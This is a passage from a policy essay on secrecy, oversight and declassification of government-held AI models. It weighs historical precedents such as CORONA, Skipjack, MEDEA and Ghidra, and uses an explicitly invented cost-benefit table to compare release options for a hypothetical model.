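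Reviewers also need to be independent of the people whose work they check. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models have dangerous cyber skills. The NSA has an obvious use for such models and was reportedly using Mythos by May. That does not prove bias, and the NSA probably knows more about cyber attacks than any other agency, but the officials the director must consult also work for the executive branch.

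Overseers with more formal independence have recently lost some of it. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half. After those dismissals, an inspector general may still write a harsh report on a favoured AI programme, but doing so takes more courage.

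Finally, reviewers must be able to report a disagreement to someone who can act on it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not say so publicly. The public found out three months later from the leak about phone records.

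That programme's history is the best available test of review by people with clearances, because two groups of them examined it under different conditions. From 2006 a secret court approved it more than 30 times, usually after hearing only from the government. In 2009 one of the court's judges found that the NSA had broken the programme's rules and misdescribed how it worked, but the court kept renewing it.

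After the leak, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal watchdog, reviewed the same programme. Its members also had clearances and read secret files, but they held public hearings, listened to the programme's critics and published their conclusions in January 2014. They found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Three of the five members thought the programme was unlawful, and the other two published their reasons for disagreeing.

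This case suggests that people with clearances can do this work well when they hear from critics and are allowed to publish. But one programme is a small sample, and the board, unlike the secret court, had the benefit of a leak. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to issue new reports.

An agency could make cleared evaluation of the example model credible by committing to those conditions in advance. It could let an outside body choose the reviewers, give them access to all the logs, and allow them to publish a short unclassified statement of what they examined, what the agency refused to show them, and how many of them dissented. Announcing that two out of five reviewers thought the testing was inadequate would not expose any informant or submarine, and a congressional committee would know which two reviewers to question.

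## What secrecy costs science, and what it buys

Cleared reviewers can search a secret model for faults, but they cannot do the work of all the scientists who might have built on it. A government that classifies a technical advance hopes to stay ahead of its rivals, but it also slows down everyone who lacks access, including most of its own country's scientists. Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on how long the lead would last and how much useful work the secrecy prevents. The best evidence on both comes from older technologies.

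### How secrecy slows research

In late 1969 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force on secrecy under the physicist Frederick Seitz. Its members were not opposed to military research, and one of them, Edward Teller, had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. In its final report, the Defense Science Board (1970) guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and warned the Pentagon not to count on keeping anything vital secret for more than one year. Rivals can steal a secret or work it out for themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union both guarded the hydrogen bomb closely, yet Britain and China soon had their own.

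If secrets do last five years on average, and the risk of losing one is the same every year, about 14% survive for ten years. Fewer than 1% survive for 25 years, which is how long the example model's weights could stay classified.

The task force thought that classifying technical information could easily do "far more harm than good", because it stifles criticism and keeps useful results from other American engineers. It said that the country's lead in microwave electronics and computers had grown greatly after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and that work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up in the same way after the mid-1950s. These examples are weak, since these fields might have boomed anyway. The members had more first-hand knowledge of secret laboratories, which were struggling to recruit the best scientists. Those who did join had few outside peers to catch their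 mistakes.

The task force wanted to leave nearly all research and early development open and to classify only detailed designs and manufacturing techniques. It estimated that this, with shorter time limits, could cut the volume of classified technical information by as much as 90%. Like the five-year figure, this estimate was the judgement of experienced people, not a measurement. The "major surgery" that Seitz prescribed for the Pentagon did not happen, and in 1997 the Moynihan Commission found the classification system's basic structure unchanged.

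*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) later measured some of these effects with American patents. From July 1940 the Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret, and those who disobeyed soon risked two years in prison. It issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one patent application in 25. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the remaining orders, except those on nuclear energy.

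Officials had picked out the more important inventions, so simply comparing secret patents with public ones would be misleading. Gross instead used the fact that secrecy ended on the same date for all of them. An invention filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 was secret for a few months at most. For each filing year, Gross compared the secret patents with public ones from the same technical field, then checked whether the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. As a further check, Gross used applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left public.

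Among patents whose owners had no contract with the wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited in later patents than secret patents from 1940. The difference came from inventions filed three or four years afterwards, and then faded. A generation of follow-on inventions was missing, although other inventors had not permanently forgotten the secret work. Gross found no effect on the patents of the research office's contractors, and no clear effect when the two groups were combined. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers, and they had the government as a customer, either of which may have protected them from the effect.

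Firms also changed what they worked on. Those with a large share of secret patents in one field were more likely to stop patenting in it. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without contracts. Some may have kept inventing but avoided the Patent Office, though Gross thinks large firms would then have reacted more than small ones. At the chemical company Du Pont, the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues included almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents but about 10% of those from ordinary patents, a difference that had disappeared by 1949.

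The orders kept the technology out of public view. Gross traced more than 1,000 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Use of the words from secret patents jumped in books and other patents only in 1945, when the orders ended. However, this method can detect only what people published, so it would miss secrets passed to Soviet spies. Gross also left out patents from the atomic bomb project, the best-known target of Soviet espionage.

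### Discoveries made twice

Secrecy also cannot stop outsiders from making the same discovery. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proved that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, which cryptographers had assumed was impossible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and shares the product. Anybody can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, and working them out from the product took too long to be practical. The technique, now called public-key cryptography, later protected much of the internet's traffic.

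Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote up almost the same method in April 1977. GCHQ had been less than three and a half years ahead, going by the dates Ellis gives for the secret papers in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. In August 1976 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, wrote up a way for two people to agree on a key, some time after he had thought of it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method that November. GCHQ did not disclose its work publicly until 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, so the work stayed secret for 20 years after GCHQ had lost its lead.

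The closed community took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while outsiders took about ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first public paper to the MIT one. One comparison proves little, but many more people could work on the public problem. Outsiders also saw more uses for the idea. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, observes that digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message, never occurred to the British. He adds that they did not see the technique as a solution to key management, which seems unfair, because Ellis recalled starting from the armed forces' difficulty with managing keys.

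Ellis defended the secrecy by arguing that most sciences gain from publication, but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. That is a reasonable argument for the years before 1977, but afterward the secrecy protected only the fact that GCHQ had found the method first. Ellis declined to describe any applications, so outsiders can't judge what Britain gained from its head start.

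American scientists working on laser fusion had to keep quiet about things that foreigners were publishing. The research uses powerful lasers to crush a small pellet of hydrogen fuel until it ignites, which might one day produce electricity. The National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990) explains that the physics of heating and burning the fuel is the same as in a nuclear weapon. By then the programme had cost $2.52 billion since 1963 and supported about 1,250 scientists and engineers.

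The United States published the results of most experiments but withheld the dimensions and other details of the pellets, so other scientists could not properly check the work. Japanese researchers had been publishing their own pellet designs for years. Americans could not discuss theirs with foreigners, or even with American colleagues who lacked a special clearance, and the Energy Department sometimes forbade them to attend international conferences. This account comes from the newsletter of Fusion Power Associates, a group that promotes fusion research, in an issue headed *Renewable Energy Groups Covet Fusion's Budget*. It reports that the department's classification officials had for years been willing to relax the rules, but State Department officials working to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons resisted, and then a member of the National Security Council's staff delayed the decision.

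On 7 December 1993, after a review of more than three years, the department declassified most aspects of pellet design. It announced that the classified share of the research had fallen from 70% to 20%, but the group's president called the 70% figure a "gross exaggeration", so the release was probably smaller than it sounded. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that the department acknowledged in its announcement that much of the foreign work duplicated earlier American results. Foreign laboratories had spent money finding out what Americans already knew, and the Americans had lost the chance to publish first.

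The Department of Energy used numerical limits to separate the energy research from the weapons research. Its *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999) records that the 1993 decision covered pellets less than a centimetre across that absorbed less than 10 megajoules of energy. The decision excluded both pellets that imitated a weapon design and most results from secret computer programs. In 1998, the department released data from related underground nuclear tests.

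The State Department had a serious concern about weapons, and nobody has measured whether the secrecy slowed a foreign weapons programme. But withholding details that were already available in Japanese journals could hardly have slowed one.

### What scientists would want from a state-held model

The Energy Department now faces the same problem with AI. A presidential order of November 2025 created the Genesis Mission to link the country's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one AI platform. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). All 17 national laboratories take part, including the three that design nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *Models Team Fact Sheet* describes the shared library of models and agents they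 are developing.

Some of this work is meant to be public. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) invited companies, universities and research institutions to help it build scientific models with open weights, which anyone can download. A related platform, the American Science Cloud, gave 342 organisations, including universities and private companies, access in its first round, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research*.

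But the mission's data team also prepares data from the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency, some of which is presumably secret. A model for laser fusion would benefit from both the open and the weapons data. If the department trained one model on everything, the model would probably become secret, and most of those 342 organisations could not use it. A version trained only on data within limits like those of 1993 would cover less, but the department could share it with everyone.

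Different scientists would want different parts of a state-held model. A chemist who wants to predict how a material behaves needs the weights, or at least a way to query the model. Someone building a better model would learn more from the training methods, which also work on other data. Test results help a laboratory decide whether to use the model at all.

Releasing negative findings may do the least harm, and they may also be the easiest to overlook. Suppose the agency behind the example model spent $200,000 on a training method that made its answers worse. If ten other laboratories each repeat the experiment because nobody warned them, they waste $2 million in total. A failed idea can also help someone with a different problem. Ellis got the idea for his proof from a 1944 Bell Telephone report that described keeping calls secret by having the listener add noise to the line and subtract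 it afterwards. The scheme was impractical, but it convinced him that a receiver could get a secure message without a key.

By the Seitz task force's reasoning, test results, failures and general methods should usually be open because they are research. The weights and exact training settings, which many scientists want most, are closer to blueprints and manufacturing techniques. The case for keeping them secret is therefore among the strongest, but only while the model can do something that public models can't.

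Most scientists would lose little if the example model stayed secret. It was trained on intelligence reports, and a current public model would be more useful to a biologist or an engineer. The exceptions are historians and researchers who study how models memorise text. Scientists also lose little from the secrecy around the o3 model on Venado, because it is a public model. Its scientific value is in what the laboratory's staff learned by using it, and those findings fall under the ordinary rules for research results.

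### How long a lead lasts

Secrecy can preserve a model's lead only until rivals catch up or steal the model. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best commercial ones. A government that fine-tunes a commercial model may get further ahead at its own specialised tasks, but rivals can fine-tune open models on their own data too.

The task force's guesses allow a rough estimate of the benefits of secrecy. The table assumes that the risk of losing the secret is constant and that a thief gets the whole model.

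| Time until public models catch up | Average lead kept if secrets last five years on average | Average lead kept if they last one year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 10 months |
| 5 years | 38 months | 12 months |

When public models are only six months behind, security makes little difference, because they catch up before most thieves succeed. An agency that keeps such a model secret for 25 years to protect the model's abilities gets at most half a year of advantage, and the secrecy hinders scientists for the other 24 and a half. If the agency has other reasons for secrecy, such as an informant's name in the training data, it should rely on those.

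Six months can still matter a great deal. During a war, or while engineers repair a dangerous flaw in widely used software, an agency might reasonably accept almost any harm to science for that long.

### A model far ahead of the public ones

The case for secrecy is much stronger when a government has a model that is years ahead of any outside government. Suppose a state-built model could reliably find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations, five years before any public model could. Publishing its weights would immediately give that ability to hostile governments and criminal gangs.

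The argument that rivals will discover things anyway is weaker for AI models. A country that reads an open paper on nuclear physics still has to build the factories, which may take a decade. Whoever downloads a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the computers to run it. Even the Seitz task force wanted to keep major weaknesses in working systems secret until somebody had fixed them. The government could use the five years to find and repair the flaws, so the model would be much less dangerous by the time others caught up.

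This argument depends on preventing theft of the model, which would be valuable enough to attract the most capable thieves. If the model were as hard to protect as the task force thought vital secrets were, a five-year lead would shrink to about one year. The task force also warned that any lead is temporary unless another advance follows it, and secrecy shuts out some of the scientists most likely to make that advance. The wartime contractors' experience suggests that letting trusted outsiders work with the model might partly avoid this problem.

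A government in this position would also have to be more careful about announcements. Publishing a test score for the example model reveals little, because everyone knows that language models can summarise reports. A score far beyond any public model's would show rivals that the goal was within reach and worth paying for. Before 1970, cryptographers had no reason to look for a method like Ellis's, since they were sure none existed. The task force doubted that such knowledge could be contained for long, and observed that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can work, secret.

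A large lead justifies secrecy only while it lasts. By Ellis's account, British cryptographers normally disclosed a secret only after someone had clearly shown that keeping it had no further benefit. Under that rule, a method that anyone could read about in 1977 stayed officially secret until 1997. If officials had instead needed to show each year that the secrecy still had a benefit, they would have struggled to justify it after the first few years.

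## Choosing what to release

An agency that can no longer justify keeping everything about the example model secret does not have to publish the weights. It has at least seven options, listed here from least to most open.

| Option | What outsiders get | Can the agency take it back? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce that the model exists | One fact | No | The spy satellite agency, 1992 |
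| Publish test results | Scores and known faults | No, but they go out of date | Skipjack panel, 1993 |
| Publish methods | Training code and lessons learned | No | Tolman Committee, 1945–46 |
| Lower the secrecy level | Nothing directly, but more staff and contractors can use the model | Mostly | Ghidra, before 2019 |
| Give outside scientists supervised access | Answers, after a review | Mostly | MEDEA, 1992–2015 |
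| Publish a version retrained without secrets | A similar model | No | MEDEA's blurred images, 1990s |
| Publish the full weights | The model itself | No | CORONA, 1995; Skipjack, 1998; Ghidra, 2019 |

Under the White House's 2009 order, an official with original classification authority may change a classification level, so the agency could lower the model's level and later raise it again. It could also end the scientists' access at any time, though they would remember what they had seen. But it can't take back what it publishes, which matters far more for the weights than for a test score.

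### Announcements and test results

The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had flown them for about three decades when the Defense Department admitted in 1992 that the office existed. Baker and Zall, in *The MEDEA Program*, describe the admission as well-timed for scientists who wanted the satellites' old photographs, since officials could hardly have published them while the office was secret. A fine-tuned model is easier to hide than a satellite agency, because an agency can make one for a few hundred dollars' worth of computing and tell nobody. Outsiders are therefore less likely to force officials to admit that a model exists.

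John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist, reviewed nuclear weapons papers for release after the Second World War. He described a recurring argument about such admissions. Some reviewers feared that a laboratory's interest in a subject would show rivals what it was building, while the same facts published elsewhere might seem to reflect only scientific curiosity. Others replied that a capable rival would recognize the information's value whatever its source. On either view, announcing the example model would tell rivals very little.

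An agency can also publish test results and keep the model secret. The US government tried this in 1993 with Skipjack, the NSA's secret cipher for a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let police obtain the key. It invited eleven outside experts to examine the cipher under security clearances and report publicly. Five accepted, and they met for six days in June and July. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 28 July 1993) found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher by a shortcut, or that anyone would break it by trying every key within the next 30 to 40 years.

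The panel admitted that a full evaluation would have taken many years, so it mostly reviewed the NSA's own evaluation and added some tests. It concluded that Skipjack would remain strong even if enemies knew how it worked. It still wanted the design kept secret, partly because the design might reveal techniques that protected classified information. The panel had postponed its report on the rest of the system. In 1994, according to Crypto Museum, Matt Blaze of AT&T found a serious weakness in that part that let users evade police access.

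Five years after the panel's report, the NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher. The Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) says the aim was for companies to make cheap security products compatible with a card the military already used. The cipher went online on 24 June 1998. A day later, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) circulated *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, which reported what they had found in several hours. After a week they had an attack on a version that left out three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations (a simple way of combining bits). The attack took seconds on a personal computer. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes another attack, on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, that needed about a quarter of the work of trying every key.

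Outsiders did not break the full Skipjack cipher, so the panel's verdict held up. But the public learned more about the cipher's safety margin in a week than in the previous five years. Outsiders would not learn about the example model so quickly. A cipher is a short, exact recipe designed to be safe even if enemies read it, and the NSA knew precisely what it was publishing. The model has 100 billion weights trained on secret reports. It was not designed to be safe for enemies to read, and an agency that released it would not know precisely what the weights contained.

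### Methods

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, had to decide after the war which of its discoveries scientists could publish. On 2 November 1945 its head, General Leslie Groves, appointed a committee of seven scientists, chaired by Richard Tolman and including Robert Oppenheimer. The committee reported 15 days later.

The Tolman Committee sorted the project's knowledge by topic into three classes. Class I, for immediate release, included basic science, general-purpose instruments, most medical research and the chemistry of fluorine, which mattered to industry. Class II covered knowledge that would help the country in the long run but bore directly on making or using bombs, so its release would depend on international events. Class III covered weapon designs, production figures and stockpiles, and would stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really fallen.

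To categorize a topic, the committee weighed the benefits of publication against harm to military security, diplomacy and the government's patents. If others could easily work something out, the committee counted that as a reason to release it. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that the committee considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" as another reason, but decided against it. An agency could make the same distinction with a model. It loses little by publishing a method that any competent engineer could reproduce, but a suspicion that spies will eventually steal the weights is a poor reason to release them.

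An earlier rule, for the project's official public history, offers a practical way to judge this. One of its tests was whether 15 competent people, no more than five of them senior, could discover a fact in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. Most of the example model's training methods would pass a similar test in which the 15 people had a public model and some rented processors.

President Truman approved the committee's policy in March 1946, and the first declassification guide appeared on 30 March, less than five months after Groves had asked for advice. Carrying out the policy took longer. Until the project's scientists complained, the Army blocked anything the guide did not specifically list as unclassified. Reviewers released about 500 documents by the end of the year, but many outside scientists dismissed them as insignificant, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee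 Reports*, a history from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000.

The committee had also proposed declassifying a few whole fields at once. By Manley's account, public panic about anything connected with "the Atom" delayed official recognition of unclassified fields until September 1948. The committee's reports stayed secret until the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*.

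The three-class scheme would work well for the material related to the example model. General training methods belong in Class I, scores on secret tests in Class II, and the most sensitive reports in Class III. The model's weights don't fit in any one class, because they may contain information from all three.

### Supervised access and altered copies

MEDEA was a group of environmental scientists whom the CIA allowed to study data from spy satellites. This access took years to arrange. President Carter asked the CIA to consider declassification in 1978, but the agency released nothing. Al Gore, then a senator, asked again in 1990. In October 1992 the CIA set up a task force of about 70 scientists with high-level clearances, and the task force became MEDEA the following year.

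Baker and Zall, who both took part, recall that the scientists soon asked for different pictures, because images of military targets were of little use to an oceanographer. The agencies agreed to take about 1,800 images of subjects such as sea ice, glaciers and forests. For public release, engineers reduced the resolution to one metre and developed a way to stop anyone restoring the original detail. By 1999 thousands of these blurred images were public. Researchers used such data to show that the edges of fast-moving ice streams in West Antarctica had shifted, which many experts had doubted.

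The access depended on political patrons. *CIA Ends Its Climate Research Program* (Defense One, 2015) reports that MEDEA ended in 2001, resumed in 2008 with help from Senator Dianne Feinstein, and closed again in 2015. When the scientists returned, they found that the satellites had kept photographing Arctic ice for eight years because nobody had cancelled the instruction. An agency could withdraw supervised access to the example model just as easily. That makes supervised access safer for the agency but less reliable for historians, who could lose it partway through a book.

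A historian using a model would also see less than MEDEA's scientists did, because they could study everything in a photograph, while she would see only the answers to her own questions. Reviewers would have to clear those answers before she published them. Ten historians asking 100 questions each per day would give the reviewers 1,000 answers to read each day.

Making a safe copy of a model's weights is harder than blurring an image. An engineer who blurs a photograph knows what detail is gone, but can't be sure what unlearning has removed from a model, so the agency would have to retrain the model on public reports.

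### Releasing everything

CORONA was the main American spy satellite programme from 1960 to 1972. In 1992 the CIA's director set up a task force on releasing its photographs, and by early 1994 the task force had found that they no longer posed any threat to national security. The release still took another year. Ruffner (1996), a CIA historian who worked on the release, recalls in *Declassification's Great Leap Forward* that officials worried about admitting that the satellites had photographed friendly countries and the United States itself. They worried most that releasing these photographs might set a precedent that would prevent them from refusing requests for pictures from newer satellites.

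In June 1994 government lawyers advised that only the President could declassify a satellite system. Gore, by then Vice President, pushed for a separate order on CORONA instead of waiting for a general one on old records. President Clinton signed it on 22 February 1995. The White House's *Executive Order 12951* (1995) gave the agencies 18 months to hand over the photographs from CORONA and two related programmes. To address the fear of setting a precedent, the order kept all other satellite images secret until the CIA's director decided otherwise, and it required periodic reviews of them. The Defense Department similarly restricted its Skipjack release to two named algorithms.

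The order released more than 860,000 photographs, which have helped scientists explore ancient settlements and track environmental change, according to the U.S. Army. A later release brought the total to over 990,000, according to USGS's *Declassified Intelligence Satellite Photographs*. The releases did not include intelligence reports based on the photographs. Ruffner needed a team from several agencies to check about 350 pages of CORONA documents line by line, which took from March to mid-April. He then needed several more approvals.

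Officials could release the photographs in bulk because they had concluded that none needed individual protection. Nobody can reach the same conclusion about a model's weights by looking through them. People could also use a released model to answer new questions in 2036, which they can't do with a 1965 photograph of a Soviet airfield.

Ghidra is closer to a model because it is a working tool, which analysts use to take apart malicious software and see how it works. NSA staff had developed it for about 20 years, and VICE reports that its existence became public in 2017 through a leak of CIA documents. CyberScoop's *NSA puts ‘Ghidra,’ its reverse-engineering tool for malware* describes how the agency released it in stages. The NSA first moved it from classified use to sensitive but unclassified settings, where military analysts and contractors could use it, and then released it to the public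 in March 2019. An intermediate stage would help less if it only moved the example model from Secret to Confidential, because networks that carry Secret material can also carry Confidential material.

Two people reviewed each of Ghidra's more than 1.2 million lines of code before release, according to *NSA Researchers Talk Development, Release of Ghidra SRE Tool* (Sheridan, 2019). Within about a day of the release, an outside researcher reported a bug the reviewers had missed, which could let attackers run their own code on a user's machine, but only when Ghidra was in a special debugging mode (Help Net Security, *NSA unveils Ghidra reverse engineering tool at RSA Conference 2019*, 2019). The NSA fixed it within weeks, according to SecurityWeek.

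The release of Ghidra went well. NSA (2023) counted over a million downloads and 26 further versions in four years, and the agency had adopted improvements from the public. Colleges teach with Ghidra, and New Hampshire used it to investigate a disputed 2020 election. NSA (2019) also gave easier hiring as one of its reasons for the release. But reviewers could read Ghidra's code, and the code was not trained on the NSA's secret files.

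### The public-interest test

Officials released CORONA's photographs because they saw no remaining harm in doing so. Section 3.1(d) of Executive Order 13526 covers harder cases, such as the error rates of a model that helped to target a hospital, where the public interest in release may outweigh the harm. The head of the agency or the senior official who oversees its classified information decides these cases.

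The Congressional Research Service's (2025) account of current rules still quotes the order's limit to "some exceptional cases". But *Discretionary declassification* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), the government-wide rule that implements the test, omits that limit and lets agencies declassify whenever the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy. Agencies may also set up discretionary programmes separate from their usual reviews. The defence agency could therefore meet every year to apply the test to its models.

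Agencies appear to use the test rarely, though there seems to be no public count. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Declassification of “Properly Classified” Information* points to a likely reason, that nobody has a formal way to ask whether the public should see information even though it meets the standard for secrecy. Requests and internal challenges do not cover such information, so an agency that shows that the standard is met need not consider the question. The Federation wants a procedure for raising it, with a decision that is not left to the classifying agency alone.

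The Tolman Committee weighed benefit against harm for every topic. Congress set a stricter test in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which let officials release nuclear data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". Quist reports that officials found this hard to conclude about almost any technical fact, because any such fact might help an adversary a little.

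### The case against release

When the NSA fixed Ghidra's bug, users could replace the old version with the new one. If somebody recovers a secret from the example model's published weights, the agency can post a corrected file, but anyone who kept the first file still has the secret. Current policy also favours caution. Government Executive reports that the June 2026 memorandum on national security AI directs agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries.

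Smaller releases carry a risk too, because AI may be able to piece together secrets from harmless-looking documents. Klein suggests that a model could detect habits the writers did not know they had, such as the adjectives officials tend to use for one kind of technology. It could also search far more material than a foreign service's few specialists could read. The censored and complete versions of a document would together be especially valuable training material. An agency can test a release against current models, but it cannot know what later models will find in it.

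Test results that aren't secret individually might reveal a secret when published together. Suppose the agency publishes the example model's scores by subject, and the model correctly answers 90% of questions about one foreign navy but only 55% of those about other navies. The difference suggests where the agency has its best sources. The agency could publish only the overall score, but researchers would learn less.

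Klein describes some ways to release only part of the information. Canadian oversight bodies replace secret passages with short descriptions in square brackets, which hides the length of the missing text. An agency could do the same in a new test report, preferably with the testers writing the descriptions. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, proposed publishing what citizens need for political decisions and withholding technical detail. Klein doubts that this distinction would work in practice, because insiders would be tempted to call borderline material technical. An error rate on targeting decisions, for example, is both technical and political.

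The more an agency releases, the greater the risk that someone could piece together secrets from it. This risk is a very strong argument against publishing the weights, which may hold traces of a million pages, but a fairly weak one against publishing a single overall score. It is also a weak argument against releasing a version retrained on public reports. Anyone could train a public model on the same reports for about the same $600, so an enemy would gain little from the agency's copy, though researchers would also gain less from it than from the original model.

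### A decision for the example model

Suppose that by 2036 the agency has extended every date in its classification guide, and nothing about the model is public. Half the reports the model was trained on are now open. The company has agreed to any release, the Energy Department has cleared the Restricted Data, and public models can do everything this one can. The agency's testers have searched the weights and recovered no secrets.

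The numbers below are invented, on a scale where losing a major intelligence source, such as a tapped cable, counts as 1,000 points of harm. Benefits are measured on the same scale, after subtracting the agency's costs. The fourth column of numbers is the share of the harm that would remain if the agency noticed a problem and did what it could to reverse the release. The net score is the benefit minus the product of the chance of harm, its size and that share.

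| Option | Benefit | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Share that would remain | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the model | 5 | 1% | 50 | 100% | 4.5 |
| Publish test results | 20 | 2% | 50 | 100% | 19 |
| Publish methods | 15 | 2% | 50 | 100% | 14 |
| Lower the level to Confidential | 3 | 1% | 1,000 | 50% | −2 |
| Supervised access | 25 | 1% | 1,000 | 30% | 22 |
| Retrained version | 15 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 100% | 10 |
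| Full weights | 40 | 10% | 1,000 | 100% | −60 |

The agency should announce the model, publish the test results and methods, and let outside historians and scientists use the original under supervision. The retrained version is worth releasing if staff have time. The scores cannot be added together, because some people benefit from several options.

Publishing test results would still be worthwhile even if these guesses were far off. The chance of harm would have to rise from 2% to 40% before the expected harm outweighed the benefit. Supervised access could lose its first place more easily. If the agency could not undo any of the harm by ending access, the score would fall from 22 to 15, below that of the test results. It would fall to 2 if the agency admitted only friendly historians and the benefit dropped to 5 points.

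Whether to publish the full weights depends on the 10% chance that somebody will recover a secret the testers missed. Publishing would be better than doing nothing if that chance were below 4%, and better than supervised access if it were below 1.8%. Testing is unlikely to establish such a low figure. Suppose the closed reports contain 1,000 secrets of this importance, each with the same independent chance of being recoverable. To keep the overall risk under 1.8%, each secret's chance must be below about 1 in 55,000. To be 95% confident of that, the agency would have to plant about 165,000 invented secrets in the training data, or about one for every six pages of reports, and fail to recover any of them. Even then, the result would apply only to the attack methods the testers had tried.

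The passage of time is more likely to change the answer. The harm from exposing a secret falls as cables go out of use and the remaining reports are declassified. If the other numbers stay the same, releasing the full weights scores higher than supervised access once that harm drops below about 155 points. The agency should therefore repeat the calculation as reports are declassified, and keep the original weights in the meantime.
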